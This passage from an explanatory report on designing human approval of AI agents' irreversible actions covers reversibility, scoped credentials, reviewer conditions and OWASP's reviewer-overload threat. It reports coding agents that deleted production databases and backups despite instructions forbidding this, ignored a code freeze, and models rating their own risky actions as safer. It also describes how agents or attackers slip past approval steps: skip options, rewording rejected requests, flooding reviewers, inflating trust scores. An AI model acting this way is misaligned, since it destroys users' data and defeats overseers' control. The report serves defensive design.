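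Backups are the most familiar method, but they fail if the agent can delete them along with the original. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data, so Crane had to use a three-month-old copy. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Grigorev now keeps backups outside the control of Terraform, the tool that deleted his database. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it works. The program then stops the new database so that he pays only for storage.

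Restoring a backup erases any work people have done since the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which someone edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the old version erased that person's edit every time. A merging procedure kept the person's edit if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, but if both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

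Soft deletion hides an item for a fixed period before erasing it. Railway already did this for 48 hours when a person deleted a volume in its dashboard. But its API, which programs use, deleted the volume immediately, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Soft deletion uses extra storage, and it can conflict with a duty to erase personal data promptly. The period must also be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday, before an office that closes at weekends had reopened.

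Delaying a payment until the next morning gives staff time to cancel it. Suppliers wait longer, the organisation may lose discounts for early payment, and urgent transfers need a separate route. The delay helps only if somebody checks the queue before the payment goes out. Once the money has gone, recovering it still depends on the recipient.

A staged release applies a change to a small group first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. This takes longer and requires running two versions side by side. Staging limits how many people a mistake affects, but it does not protect the people the mistake reaches. If the first group is 1% of 50,000 customers, that is 500 people. Staging cannot help with a change that affects everyone at once, such as deleting a database they all share.

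Spending caps limit the worst credible harm, though they don't make payments reversible. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything above it. A cap on each payment alone would be weaker, because an agent limited to €500 at a time can still lose €50,000 in 100 payments. Even a cap on the total doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right accounts, and one set too low delays legitimate payments.

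None of these methods can undo disclosure, such as an agent emailing a customer list to a stranger.

### Six actions of an infrastructure agent

Suppose the online shop that can tolerate four hours of disruption has an agent to maintain its servers. Six of its possible actions might score as follows, before the shop adds any new way of undoing them:

| Action | Harm | Reversibility | Sum | Could a person judge it? | Group |
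|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read server logs | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Run freely |
| Restart a service | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Run with later audit |
| Delete a remote branch | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes, with a list of branches and their owners | Require approval |
| Rotate a key | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes, with a list of systems that use the key | Require approval |
| Drop a table in the live database | 3 | 3 | 6 | Rarely | Forbid |
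| Email all customers | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | Require approval |

Reading logs changes nothing, but the score of 1 for harm assumes that the shop keeps passwords and customer details out of them.

Restarting a service may interrupt customers as they pay, but the service is back within minutes. Waghmare and Sufi would require a person's approval every time, because they class all changes to availability as hard to recover from. That seems too strict for a two-minute interruption, provided the software limits how often the agent can restart the same service. Without a limit, an agent that keeps restarting it could take the shop offline for hours.

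A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and a remote branch is the copy on the shared server, which may be the only copy. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete every remote branch that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local copies. If the shop's software archived each branch before deleting it, the reversibility score would fall to 1 and the sum to 3, so the action would no longer need approval.

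Rotating a key means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. Any system that still uses the old key stops working, possibly including the one that takes payments. Issuing another key is easy, but finding every affected system can take hours. The shop could keep the old key valid for a day, which would bring reversibility down to 1. It should not do so if the key was stolen, because the thief would also get an extra day to use it.

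Dropping a table deletes it and all its contents. The command shows the table's name but not which programs depend on it, and restoring a backup would not recover orders placed after the backup was made. An agent rarely needs to drop a table in a live database, so the shop loses little by leaving this to an engineer. Similarly, Grigorev now runs every destructive command himself.

An email to all customers cannot be recalled, but a person can read it and check the list of recipients before it is sent. Sending it to 50 customers first would reveal some mistakes, such as a broken link. But if the message contained someone else's personal details, those 50 people would already have them.

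### Where the sorting goes wrong

Rating each action separately can miss harm that several actions cause together. Unpacking an archive and deleting duplicate resources would each have been harmless alone, but together they wiped Grigorev's live platform. In other cases, an agent reads confidential data, which alters nothing, and then sends the data out in an ordinary web request. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% can miss such harm too, because the company examined each call separately.

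One remedy is to let earlier actions raise the score of later ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any outgoing communication as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded test runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have held all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. It caught the 11 additional actions because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, so the advantage disappears when agents have no web access.

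The same command can also be harmless in a test system and disastrous in the live one. Prisma, which makes database tools, cites a request to add one field to a database that led to 87 tables being dropped, because a settings file pointed to the live database and there was no check to catch this. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, also mistook a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Each environment therefore needs its own entry in the list and its own credentials, and an agent working in the test system should have none that the live system accepts. If the software can't determine which environment a command will reach, it should assume the live one.

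Experiments suggest that models are too lenient when they rate their own actions. This supports the agencies' advice against delegating that decision to the agent, even though doing so might save effort. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models by having them rate the same actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to the conversation in which the model had apparently taken the action. The models tended to rate an action as safer when it looked like their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. In one experiment with malicious instructions hidden in code, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve the resulting insecure change.

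Letting the models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced and weak or absent for prepared examples, so a test with prepared examples can understate the risk of self-rating. People should set the ratings in advance, even though they will disagree about some of them. If a model helps, it should see the action in a fresh conversation without the agent's justification. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated check sees an action, so that the agent cannot use them to influence the decision.

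### Putting the groups into the permission system

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that PocketOS's instructions prohibited its agent from running destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent deleted the volume anyway, much as Lemkin's agent had ignored the code freeze. If the token had covered only web domains, Railway's servers would have rejected the deletion regardless of the model's reasoning.

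Warnings on a screen have a similar weakness. Prisma notes that when a warning blocks an automated command, the error message often names the option that skips the warning. An agent trying to finish its task may use that option, which would not work if the agent lacked permission to run the command.

The four groups translate fairly directly into permissions. The agent's own credential should cover only actions the agent may take freely or with later audit, and the system should log those to be audited. A separate program should hold the credential for actions that need approval and use it only after a reviewer agrees. For forbidden actions, no working credential should be anywhere the agent can look.

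The last requirement is easy to get wrong. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full authority and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS could have found the problem by using the domain token to try a deletion on a disposable project.

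Approvals that outlast the request can also undermine the grouping of actions. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, but a user's approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. A user may approve a command that downloads documentation, and a later command may begin the same way but then write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask again if the new command looks suspicious, but only if it detects the difference. Tying a standing approval to the exact operation and target is safer, because a command with any addition then goes back to the reviewer.

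## What a reviewer needs to make a real decision

Requiring a reviewer's approval before an action is useful only if the reviewer can tell when to refuse and is able to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, and an organisation can check its approval step against each of them.

### Four conditions

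The authors take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only with all of the following:

- causal power: being able to change what the system does or what results from it
- epistemic access: knowing enough about the situation, including what the danger is and what would avert it
- self-control: being able to choose an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom
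- fitting intentions: wanting to reduce the risk and being willing to make the effort

Lemkin wanted to protect his database and knew that nothing should change during the code freeze, but he had no power to intervene because the agent never asked for his approval. Grigorev could have stopped the command that deleted his course platform, and had every reason to, but he did not know what it would delete.

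Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An organisation can look for each condition with harmless requests and ordinary records:

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Reject a harmless request, then check the target system's records to see whether the action happened anyway | The agent gets the same result with another command, or managers routinely reverse rejections |
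| Epistemic access | Just after a decision, hide the screen and ask what will change, for whom, and what nobody can undo | The reviewer can only repeat the agent's summary |
| Self-control | Compare decision times with the time a careful colleague needs to read the same requests, and check that the reviewer can postpone a decision | Long and short requests get the same few seconds |
| Fitting intentions | Look at what the reviewer's targets reward, and ask what happened after the last few rejections | Rejecting a request costs the reviewer time or goodwill, and approving it costs nothing |

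Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An approval step can contain one even when every button works. If the agent may reword a rejected request and resubmit it until somebody agrees, a rejection only delays the action. The software should therefore apply the rejection to the action and its target, however the request is worded.

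Asking reviewers whether they understood a request is a poor test of epistemic access. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

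Time was more informative, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect, so a slow decision doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. But a decision made in less time than it takes to read the request is hard to defend.

General awareness of danger does not help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and nothing suggests that learning about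 incidents makes anyone careless. But a reviewer needs to know what a particular command will do, and training on past accidents doesn't provide that information.

Self-control can also rise and fall within an hour. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code had come in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern is real, seeing an obvious failure makes people attentive only briefly, which would affect how many requests one person can handle.

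A reviewer's intentions often depend on how the organisation has arranged the job. A clerk who must close the month's accounts by Friday and also approves the agent's payments has a reason to approve them. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not be someone who benefits from its output. However, an independent reviewer usually knows less about the task, so separating the roles improves intentions but weakens epistemic access. The approval request therefore has to supply the information the reviewer lacks.

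### What an approval request should contain

Suppose the accounts agent sends this request:

> Pay the outstanding invoice from Brandt Packaging? I have checked the details and everything matches.

The reviewer can't tell how much money is involved, where it will go or what the agent compared. A better request would look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Pay €48,200 to Brandt Packaging, account ending 7731, by instant transfer |
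| What cannot be undone | Once the money has gone, getting it back depends on the recipient and their bank |
| Who is affected | Brandt Packaging, which is waiting for payment, and this company, which would still owe the money if it went to the wrong account |
| Why it is needed | Agent's explanation: invoice 2291 fell due yesterday |
| Evidence from the source systems | Purchase order: €48,200, goods received. Supplier record: account number changed two days ago after an email. The last 11 payments went to an account ending 4026. No record of a call to confirm the change |

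The agent's sentence in the poor request may have been true. The account number on the invoice matched the one in the supplier record because a fraudster had provided both. A reviewer could have discovered this by opening the supplier's history, but nothing in the request gave them a reason to look.

In the better request, the program around the model takes the amount and account from the tool call and the evidence from the accounting system. Only the reason comes from the agent, and the request labels it as the agent's. This matters because, as IMDA warns, the reasoning a model writes down may not faithfully explain its actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a related benchmark, which tests whether monitoring systems can find important choices an agent did not bring to the user's attention, and evidence of those choices that the user can check.

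A survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for showing reviewers concrete changes. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of what changed in a file) reported approving destructive commands without close review less often than other developers. But careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review commands closely, so the survey cannot show that seeing diffs makes people more careful.

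The evidence can go out of date while a request waits. The program should fetch it when the reviewer opens the request and check it again just before the action runs. If the account number or the list of affected files has changed, the approval should lapse.

IMDA advises organisations to keep requests short and leave out long logs and raw data, but to include useful extras such as the risk or a confidence score. A confidence score from the agent itself could do harm. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 developers, one participant estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and still sounded very confident. Putting whatever is unusual about the request at the top, in this case the new account number, would be more useful.

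### Explaining a command in plain language

Many reviewers can't read the commands they approve. Tencent's CodeBuddy therefore adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. IMDA reproduces one for a command that copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it in a backup folder. The explanation describes each step, tells the user to expect a password prompt, and says the original database will not change because "this is a read-only operation".

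That is far better than the bare command, and it is accurate about the original database. But the command writes a backup file. Since the file name contains only the date, a second backup on the same day overwrites the first. If the second attempt fails, perhaps because the user mistypes the password, the good backup is already gone. The backup is also a complete copy of the data that anyone with access to the folder can read. A reviewer who sees "read-only" has little reason to think about either problem.

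A summary can thus mislead without containing a false statement, because its writer chooses which effects to mention. If the model that wrote the command also writes the explanation, it will probably leave out any side effect it overlooked when writing the command. An attacker who has influenced the model may also influence the explanation. The request should therefore show the exact command beside the explanation, and the software should work out simple effects itself, such as "this will replace an existing file". IMDA's account of CodeBuddy gives no figures on whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

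### Making the reviewer think first

Experimental evidence suggests that an AI's explanations can leave people worse at noticing errors than they would be without any AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either chose an answer before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to request it.

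The shares who picked the right ingredient to remove were:

| Condition | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that encourage thinking first | 57% | 27% |

Across all the questions, making people think first was not significantly better than giving them explanations alone. When the AI was wrong, making people think first more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without AI still did much better. The results for cases where the AI was wrong matter more for irreversible actions, because the reviewer is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

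The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people to decide first over simply making them wait. A forced delay did not help people find rare targets in visual search. The participants who tested the three designs were also amateurs answering questions about food, with little at stake.

Having the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's answer can still help in an approval step, because software can compare the two answers. In the payment example, the reviewer would look up the supplier's account and type in its number. If the agent has mixed up two suppliers, the numbers differ and the software stops the payment, even if the reviewer suspected nothing. The method fails when the reviewer and the agent have read the same falsified record. It also takes a lot of effort for complicated work. A reviewer who had to write several hundred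 lines of network settings before seeing the agent's version would gain little from using the agent.

A less demanding option is to ask the reviewer a question about the proposal. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the "what if" group, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions.

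The authors recommend questions about assumptions, but their own statistics make this doubtful. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the group asked about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group asked no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so reviewers' opinions are not a good guide to which questions work.

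IMDA suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions could give a written justification before they approve or reject. Requiring it only for rejections would be a mistake. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output stand because they fear they can't justify the override well enough. If approvals require a justification, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text.

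A reviewer can fill any empty text box with "Looks fine." A question whose answer software can check, such as "When did this supplier last change its account number?", is harder to evade because the reviewer has to open the record. They may still fail to see why the date matters.

### Approving a plan or a single step

An agent can ask for approval of its whole plan before it starts, or of each risky step as it comes up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, but it had an interest in that reading because it was explaining why it would replace most permission requests with an automated check.

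People may well read plans more carefully, but they may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. They may prefer another library, want a smaller change or have remembered something they forgot to say. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in while an agent was working because of misunderstandings or a wrong direction, 54% because of a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

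Rejection rates alone do not measure how much danger users detect. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 contain a dangerous step, and a user rejects 39% of all plans purely on taste. The user will reject about four of the dangerous plans by chance, and the agent may keep the dangerous step when it revises them. A 3% rejection rate for permission requests does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

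Plan approval has the advantage of showing the reviewer how the steps fit together. Grigorev might have noticed a problem with a plan to load an old record of his infrastructure and then delete everything the record listed, but only if the plan had been that specific. At the planning stage, an agent often doesn't know which files or accounts it will end up changing.

The agent may also depart from the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes developers who treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done and checked it instead of the work. Watching the agent at the same time does little to solve this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

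*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats plan preview and step confirmation as separate safeguards, with confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. This seems right. In a 40-step task with two irreversible steps, the reviewer would approve the plan first and each of those two steps later. The software would hold any other step that went beyond the plan. Approving the plan must not count as approving the irreversible steps, because their exact targets become known only later.

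Users might accept this. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### When a second reviewer helps

An organisation can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, as EU law will require for some biometric matches. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest an extra human review for consequential actions, but they give no figure for how much it helps.

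As with those matches, a second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and partial overlap is probably common. Suppose each reviewer alone misses 20% of harmful requests, but both rely on the same incomplete summary, so the second also misses 60% of the harmful requests that the first missed. Together they miss 12% (0.2 × 0.6), while two independent reviewers would miss 4%.

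Two reviewers are not independent if:

- the second can see that the first has approved
- both depend on the agent's account, or on the same falsified record
- one is the other's manager
- each assumes that the other has done the careful check

Software can hide the first person's decision until the second has decided. Giving the two people different sources helps more. For the Brandt Packaging payment, one could check the purchase order and the account history while the other phones the supplier on a number from before the recent change. Each must still judge the whole payment, because if one checks only the amount and the other only the account, the amount and the account are each checked only once.

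A second AI system is a weak substitute for a second person. One developer in the interview study gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But two agents that read the same forged invoice may make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model.

Two-person approval also stops more legitimate work. If each reviewer independently wrongly rejects 3% of harmless requests, the pair blocks almost 6% (1 − 0.97² = 0.059). These wrongful rejections, the extra labour and the waiting are reasons to reserve two-person approval for the few actions that could do the worst damage.

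### Whether using agents erodes the reviewer's skill

All these measures depend on the reviewer understanding the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents gradually erode that understanding, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

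Applied to agents, the argument is that a good reviewer needs knowledge of the field, a grasp of the current situation and the habit of questioning what they see. People keep these abilities by doing the work. Once an agent does the work, experienced staff get out of practice and new staff may never learn. Reviewers then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text. If developers treat the resulting approvals as a sign of quality and train on them, later agents may become better at winning approval and harder to oversee.

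There is decent evidence that a reviewer's skill matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An organisation should therefore choose reviewers who know the work, even if they are new to the agent.

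The evidence that using agents destroys this skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on other people's studies. For agents in particular, they rely heavily on interviews and self-reports, such as developers saying they feel distant from code they did not write. They also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is quite different from approving a payment, and lower connectivity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of ability. Following reviewers for months and measuring whether they miss more errors would provide the most direct evidence.

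Some of what looks like lost skill may be reduced effort, which people can quickly reverse. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice with the interface may explain part of the improvement, as there was no comparison group without feedback. But people can't learn to program between two rounds of an experiment, so many participants evidently had abilities they didn't use in the first round.

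Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a long plan. This shows that the comparison is weak, but people may still adapt to agents.

An organisation can act before researchers settle this. The authors recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the organisation also records how long they take and what errors they make, it will find out whether they are losing the skill. The exercise slows work for a few hours. It is most valuable for new employees, who may otherwise come to approve work they have never done themselves.

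### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the responsibility and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

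An approval step can easily shift blame to a person who wasn't shown what they needed to catch the error. Suppose a clerk approves the first version of the Brandt Packaging request, which shows neither the amount nor the new account number, and €48,200 goes to a fraudster. The log contains the clerk's name, the time and the word "approved", and the company attributes the loss to human error.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to judge whether this is fair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for averting a risk only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The clerk had a working reject button but lacked the relevant knowledge. If the clerk had the access and time to open the supplier's record, they may deserve some of the blame. If not, the blame belongs with whoever designed the request or set the pace of work. The reviewer and the organisation can also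 share responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility follows different rules, so a clerk who is morally blameless may still be legally responsible.

The organisation should store each decision together with what the reviewer saw, including the evidence on the screen and the number of requests waiting, so that an investigator can judge whether the oversight was adequate. Otherwise the investigator has only the reviewer's name and the word "approved", and the next reviewer will probably get the same uninformative request.

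## Overload: the OWASP threat and the limits of a reviewer's workload

A reviewer may have a clear request, the skill to judge it and the authority to refuse, and still approve a harmful action because it is the ninetieth request of the day. OWASP's guide to threats against AI agents lists this problem as number ten of 17, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". Neither the guide nor the main laws and frameworks on oversight give a figure for how many requests one person can handle. An organisation therefore has to set its own limit, preferably before the agent goes live, because an overloaded approval step still produces approvals and so appears to work.

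### What OWASP means by an overwhelmed reviewer

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which began in December 2001 and has been a US nonprofit since 2004, publishes free guidance on software security. Its "Top 10" lists of risks have become a common baseline in companies' security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP's guidance is not law, but a customer or auditor may well ask a company how it deals with a threat OWASP has named.

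Version 1.1 of the threat guide, from December 2025, describes the threat twice. The summary table describes T10 as an attack on any system in which people check decisions, either by exploiting the limits of human attention or by compromising how people and agents interact. The longer description covers only systems of several agents, in which an attacker sends people so many requests that they rush their approvals and look less closely. The broader description is more useful because a single agent that runs commands all day can also produce more requests than one person can read.

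OWASP gives three scenarios:

- The attacker tampers with the screen or tool through which people oversee the agent, hiding important information or adding a false context.
- The attacker burdens reviewers with too many tasks, invented deadlines and complicated decisions until they approve without proper checks.
- The attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know what to trust.

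Only the second is overload in the everyday sense. If the screen shows false information, even a reviewer with one request a day will decide wrongly. Loss of trust takes longer to have an effect. Someone who has investigated twenty false warnings about changed bank details may ignore the twenty-first, which is real.

### What OWASP recommends

The guide groups its countermeasures into playbooks, and Playbook 5 covers threats to human reviewers. Its preventive measures are:

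- ranking the review queue by risk, with the help of AI "trust scoring"
- approving low-risk actions automatically and keeping people for high-impact ones
- limiting notifications, and setting "frequency thresholds" for requests and approvals
- giving reviewers short explanations written by AI
- moving work between reviewers as their load changes
- having two agents verify any change an agent wants to make to its own goals

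The playbook also recommends watching for unexpected changes in an agent's goals, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and analysing when reviewers override the agent. Another monitoring measure, especially useful for approval steps, is to have software flag any high-risk action that a reviewer first denied and someone later approved in suspicious circumstances. This would expose an agent that rewords a rejected request until somebody agrees.

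Most of the advice on monitoring also appears, almost word for word, in OWASP's playbook on manipulation of an agent's reasoning. The advice is mainly about detecting a misbehaving agent, so an organisation could follow all of it and still not notice that its reviewer had stopped reading.

OWASP's advice on frequency thresholds is incomplete because it gives no number and does not specify what should happen to a request that exceeds the threshold. If a company sends reviewers at most 50 requests an hour and the software runs the 51st without asking anyone, an attacker can avoid review by using up the first 50.

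### How T10 differs from deception

Two other entries in OWASP's lists also involve a person approving something harmful. T15 in the threat guide, Human Manipulation, covers attackers who take control of an agent and exploit people's trust in it. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. It belongs to a separate list, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduced together with version 1.1 of the guide.

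| Entry | Why the reviewer approves | Example | Would fewer requests help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop | Too many requests, too little time, or a manipulated screen | 300 payment requests arrive on the last afternoon of the month | Yes, unless the screen is false |
| T15, Human Manipulation | Trust in an agent that an attacker controls | A hijacked assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's | Only a little |
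| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Trust in a confident recommendation or explanation | An assistant reports that a payment meets company policy, but relied on a false entry in its memory | Only a little |

The ASI09 example comes from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders. T15 and ASI09 overlap a good deal, and the difference between them matters little. T15 is somewhat wider because it includes harm that involves no approval step, such as an assistant persuading someone to click a malicious link.

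The difference between overload and deception matters more, because the remedies differ. To tell which one is the problem, an assessor can imagine the same request arriving alone, when the reviewer has plenty of time. If the reviewer would still approve it, they need better evidence, such as the supplier's payment history in the Brandt Packaging example; if they would reject it, they need fewer requests or more time. An attacker can combine the two by sending a deceptive request during a busy hour.

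Sotiropoulos names "Scaling Human Oversight" among the new risks that agents bring, but none of the ten entries in the newer list has workload as its title. A company that relies only on that list may never ask how many requests its reviewers receive.

### Overload without an attacker

Ordinary business can overload a reviewer just as well as an attacker can, though OWASP presents T10 as an attack. A second department may start using an agent and send its requests to the same reviewer. A software update may make an agent ask before each file instead of once per folder. An accounts agent will have more invoices to pay at the end of the month. In each case the reviewer ends up skimming, and is as likely to approve an accidental harmful request as a malicious one.

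The focus on attackers can also put the wrong people in charge of the problem. A security team will look for intruders and suspicious traffic, and it will find nothing wrong with 300 genuine invoices. Whoever manages the reviewers' time also needs to be responsible for the risk.

Some of OWASP's mitigations for other threats add to the reviewer's workload. The guide recommends human confirmation of high-risk actions to counter deceptive agents, manual review of AI-written code that would run with elevated privileges, and explicit user approval whenever a tool performs a financial, medical or administrative function. Each is sensible alone, but an organisation that adopts them all may send one person a request for every invoice, script and account change. It should add up the requests from all its safeguards before introducing another.

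Two measures in Playbook 5 reduce the work but make the reviewer depend on more software. The first is the trust score. If the queue is sorted by score, lowest first, and the reviewer has time for 60 of 100 requests, a harmful request with a high score may be number 95 and go unreviewed. An attacker who can influence the text given to the scoring model may be able to raise the request's score. If the score rises with good behaviour, an agent can also earn a high one with hundreds of harmless actions and then receive little scrutiny for a harmful one.

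The second is the AI-written summary, which can leave out an important effect, as CodeBuddy's did when it called a backup "read-only". A summary saves time only if the reviewer reads it instead of the underlying record. For irreversible actions, the organisation should assume that the reviewer reads both when it calculates the time per request.

### Three questions for an assessor

OWASP's category becomes more useful for judging an approval step if an assessor turns it into three questions.

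The assessor should check whether the volume of requests can exceed the reviewer's capacity, which is the number of decisions a person can make in a period before their catch rate falls below what the organisation requires. The comparison should use the busiest hour or day, since averages hide peaks. An agent that sends 12 requests on each of 19 working days and 172 on the twentieth averages 20 a day. The count must include requests from every agent that uses the same reviewer, and repeated requests after a failure. It should also allow for the highest number of requests the agents could send if one malfunctioned or came under attack.

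To find out whether anyone can distort what the reviewer sees, the assessor should trace each item on the screen, including any AI-written summary or risk score, to whatever produced it. The assessor should also check what sets the order of the queue, since the order affects which requests the reviewer sees before getting tired.

When the review queue is full, the software can run the action, hold it or refuse it. Some systems have no explicit rule for this, so the outcome may depend on a timeout that a developer chose for another reason. The easiest way to find out what a system does is to fill the queue of a test system with harmless requests, leave them unanswered and see whether any action runs.

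Oversight can fail because of a bad answer to the third question, even when the answers to the others are good. If requests run without approval after an hour, even an excellent reviewer protects the organisation only while they keep up with the requests.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

More human review sounds safer, but it can let more harm through if each extra request makes the reviewer less attentive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model of coding agents. An automated check gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is:

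r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r(l) is the probability of catching a harmful action at that point. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 98% at the 26th and 60% at the 45th. It reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

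A harmful action can therefore get through in two ways. The automated check may let it run, or the check may escalate it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Escalating more actions makes the first kind of miss rarer and the second more common. Turan simulated the balance on 125 actions, with these results:

| Reviewer capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Harmful actions that got through at the best rate | Harmful actions that got through with full escalation |
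|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

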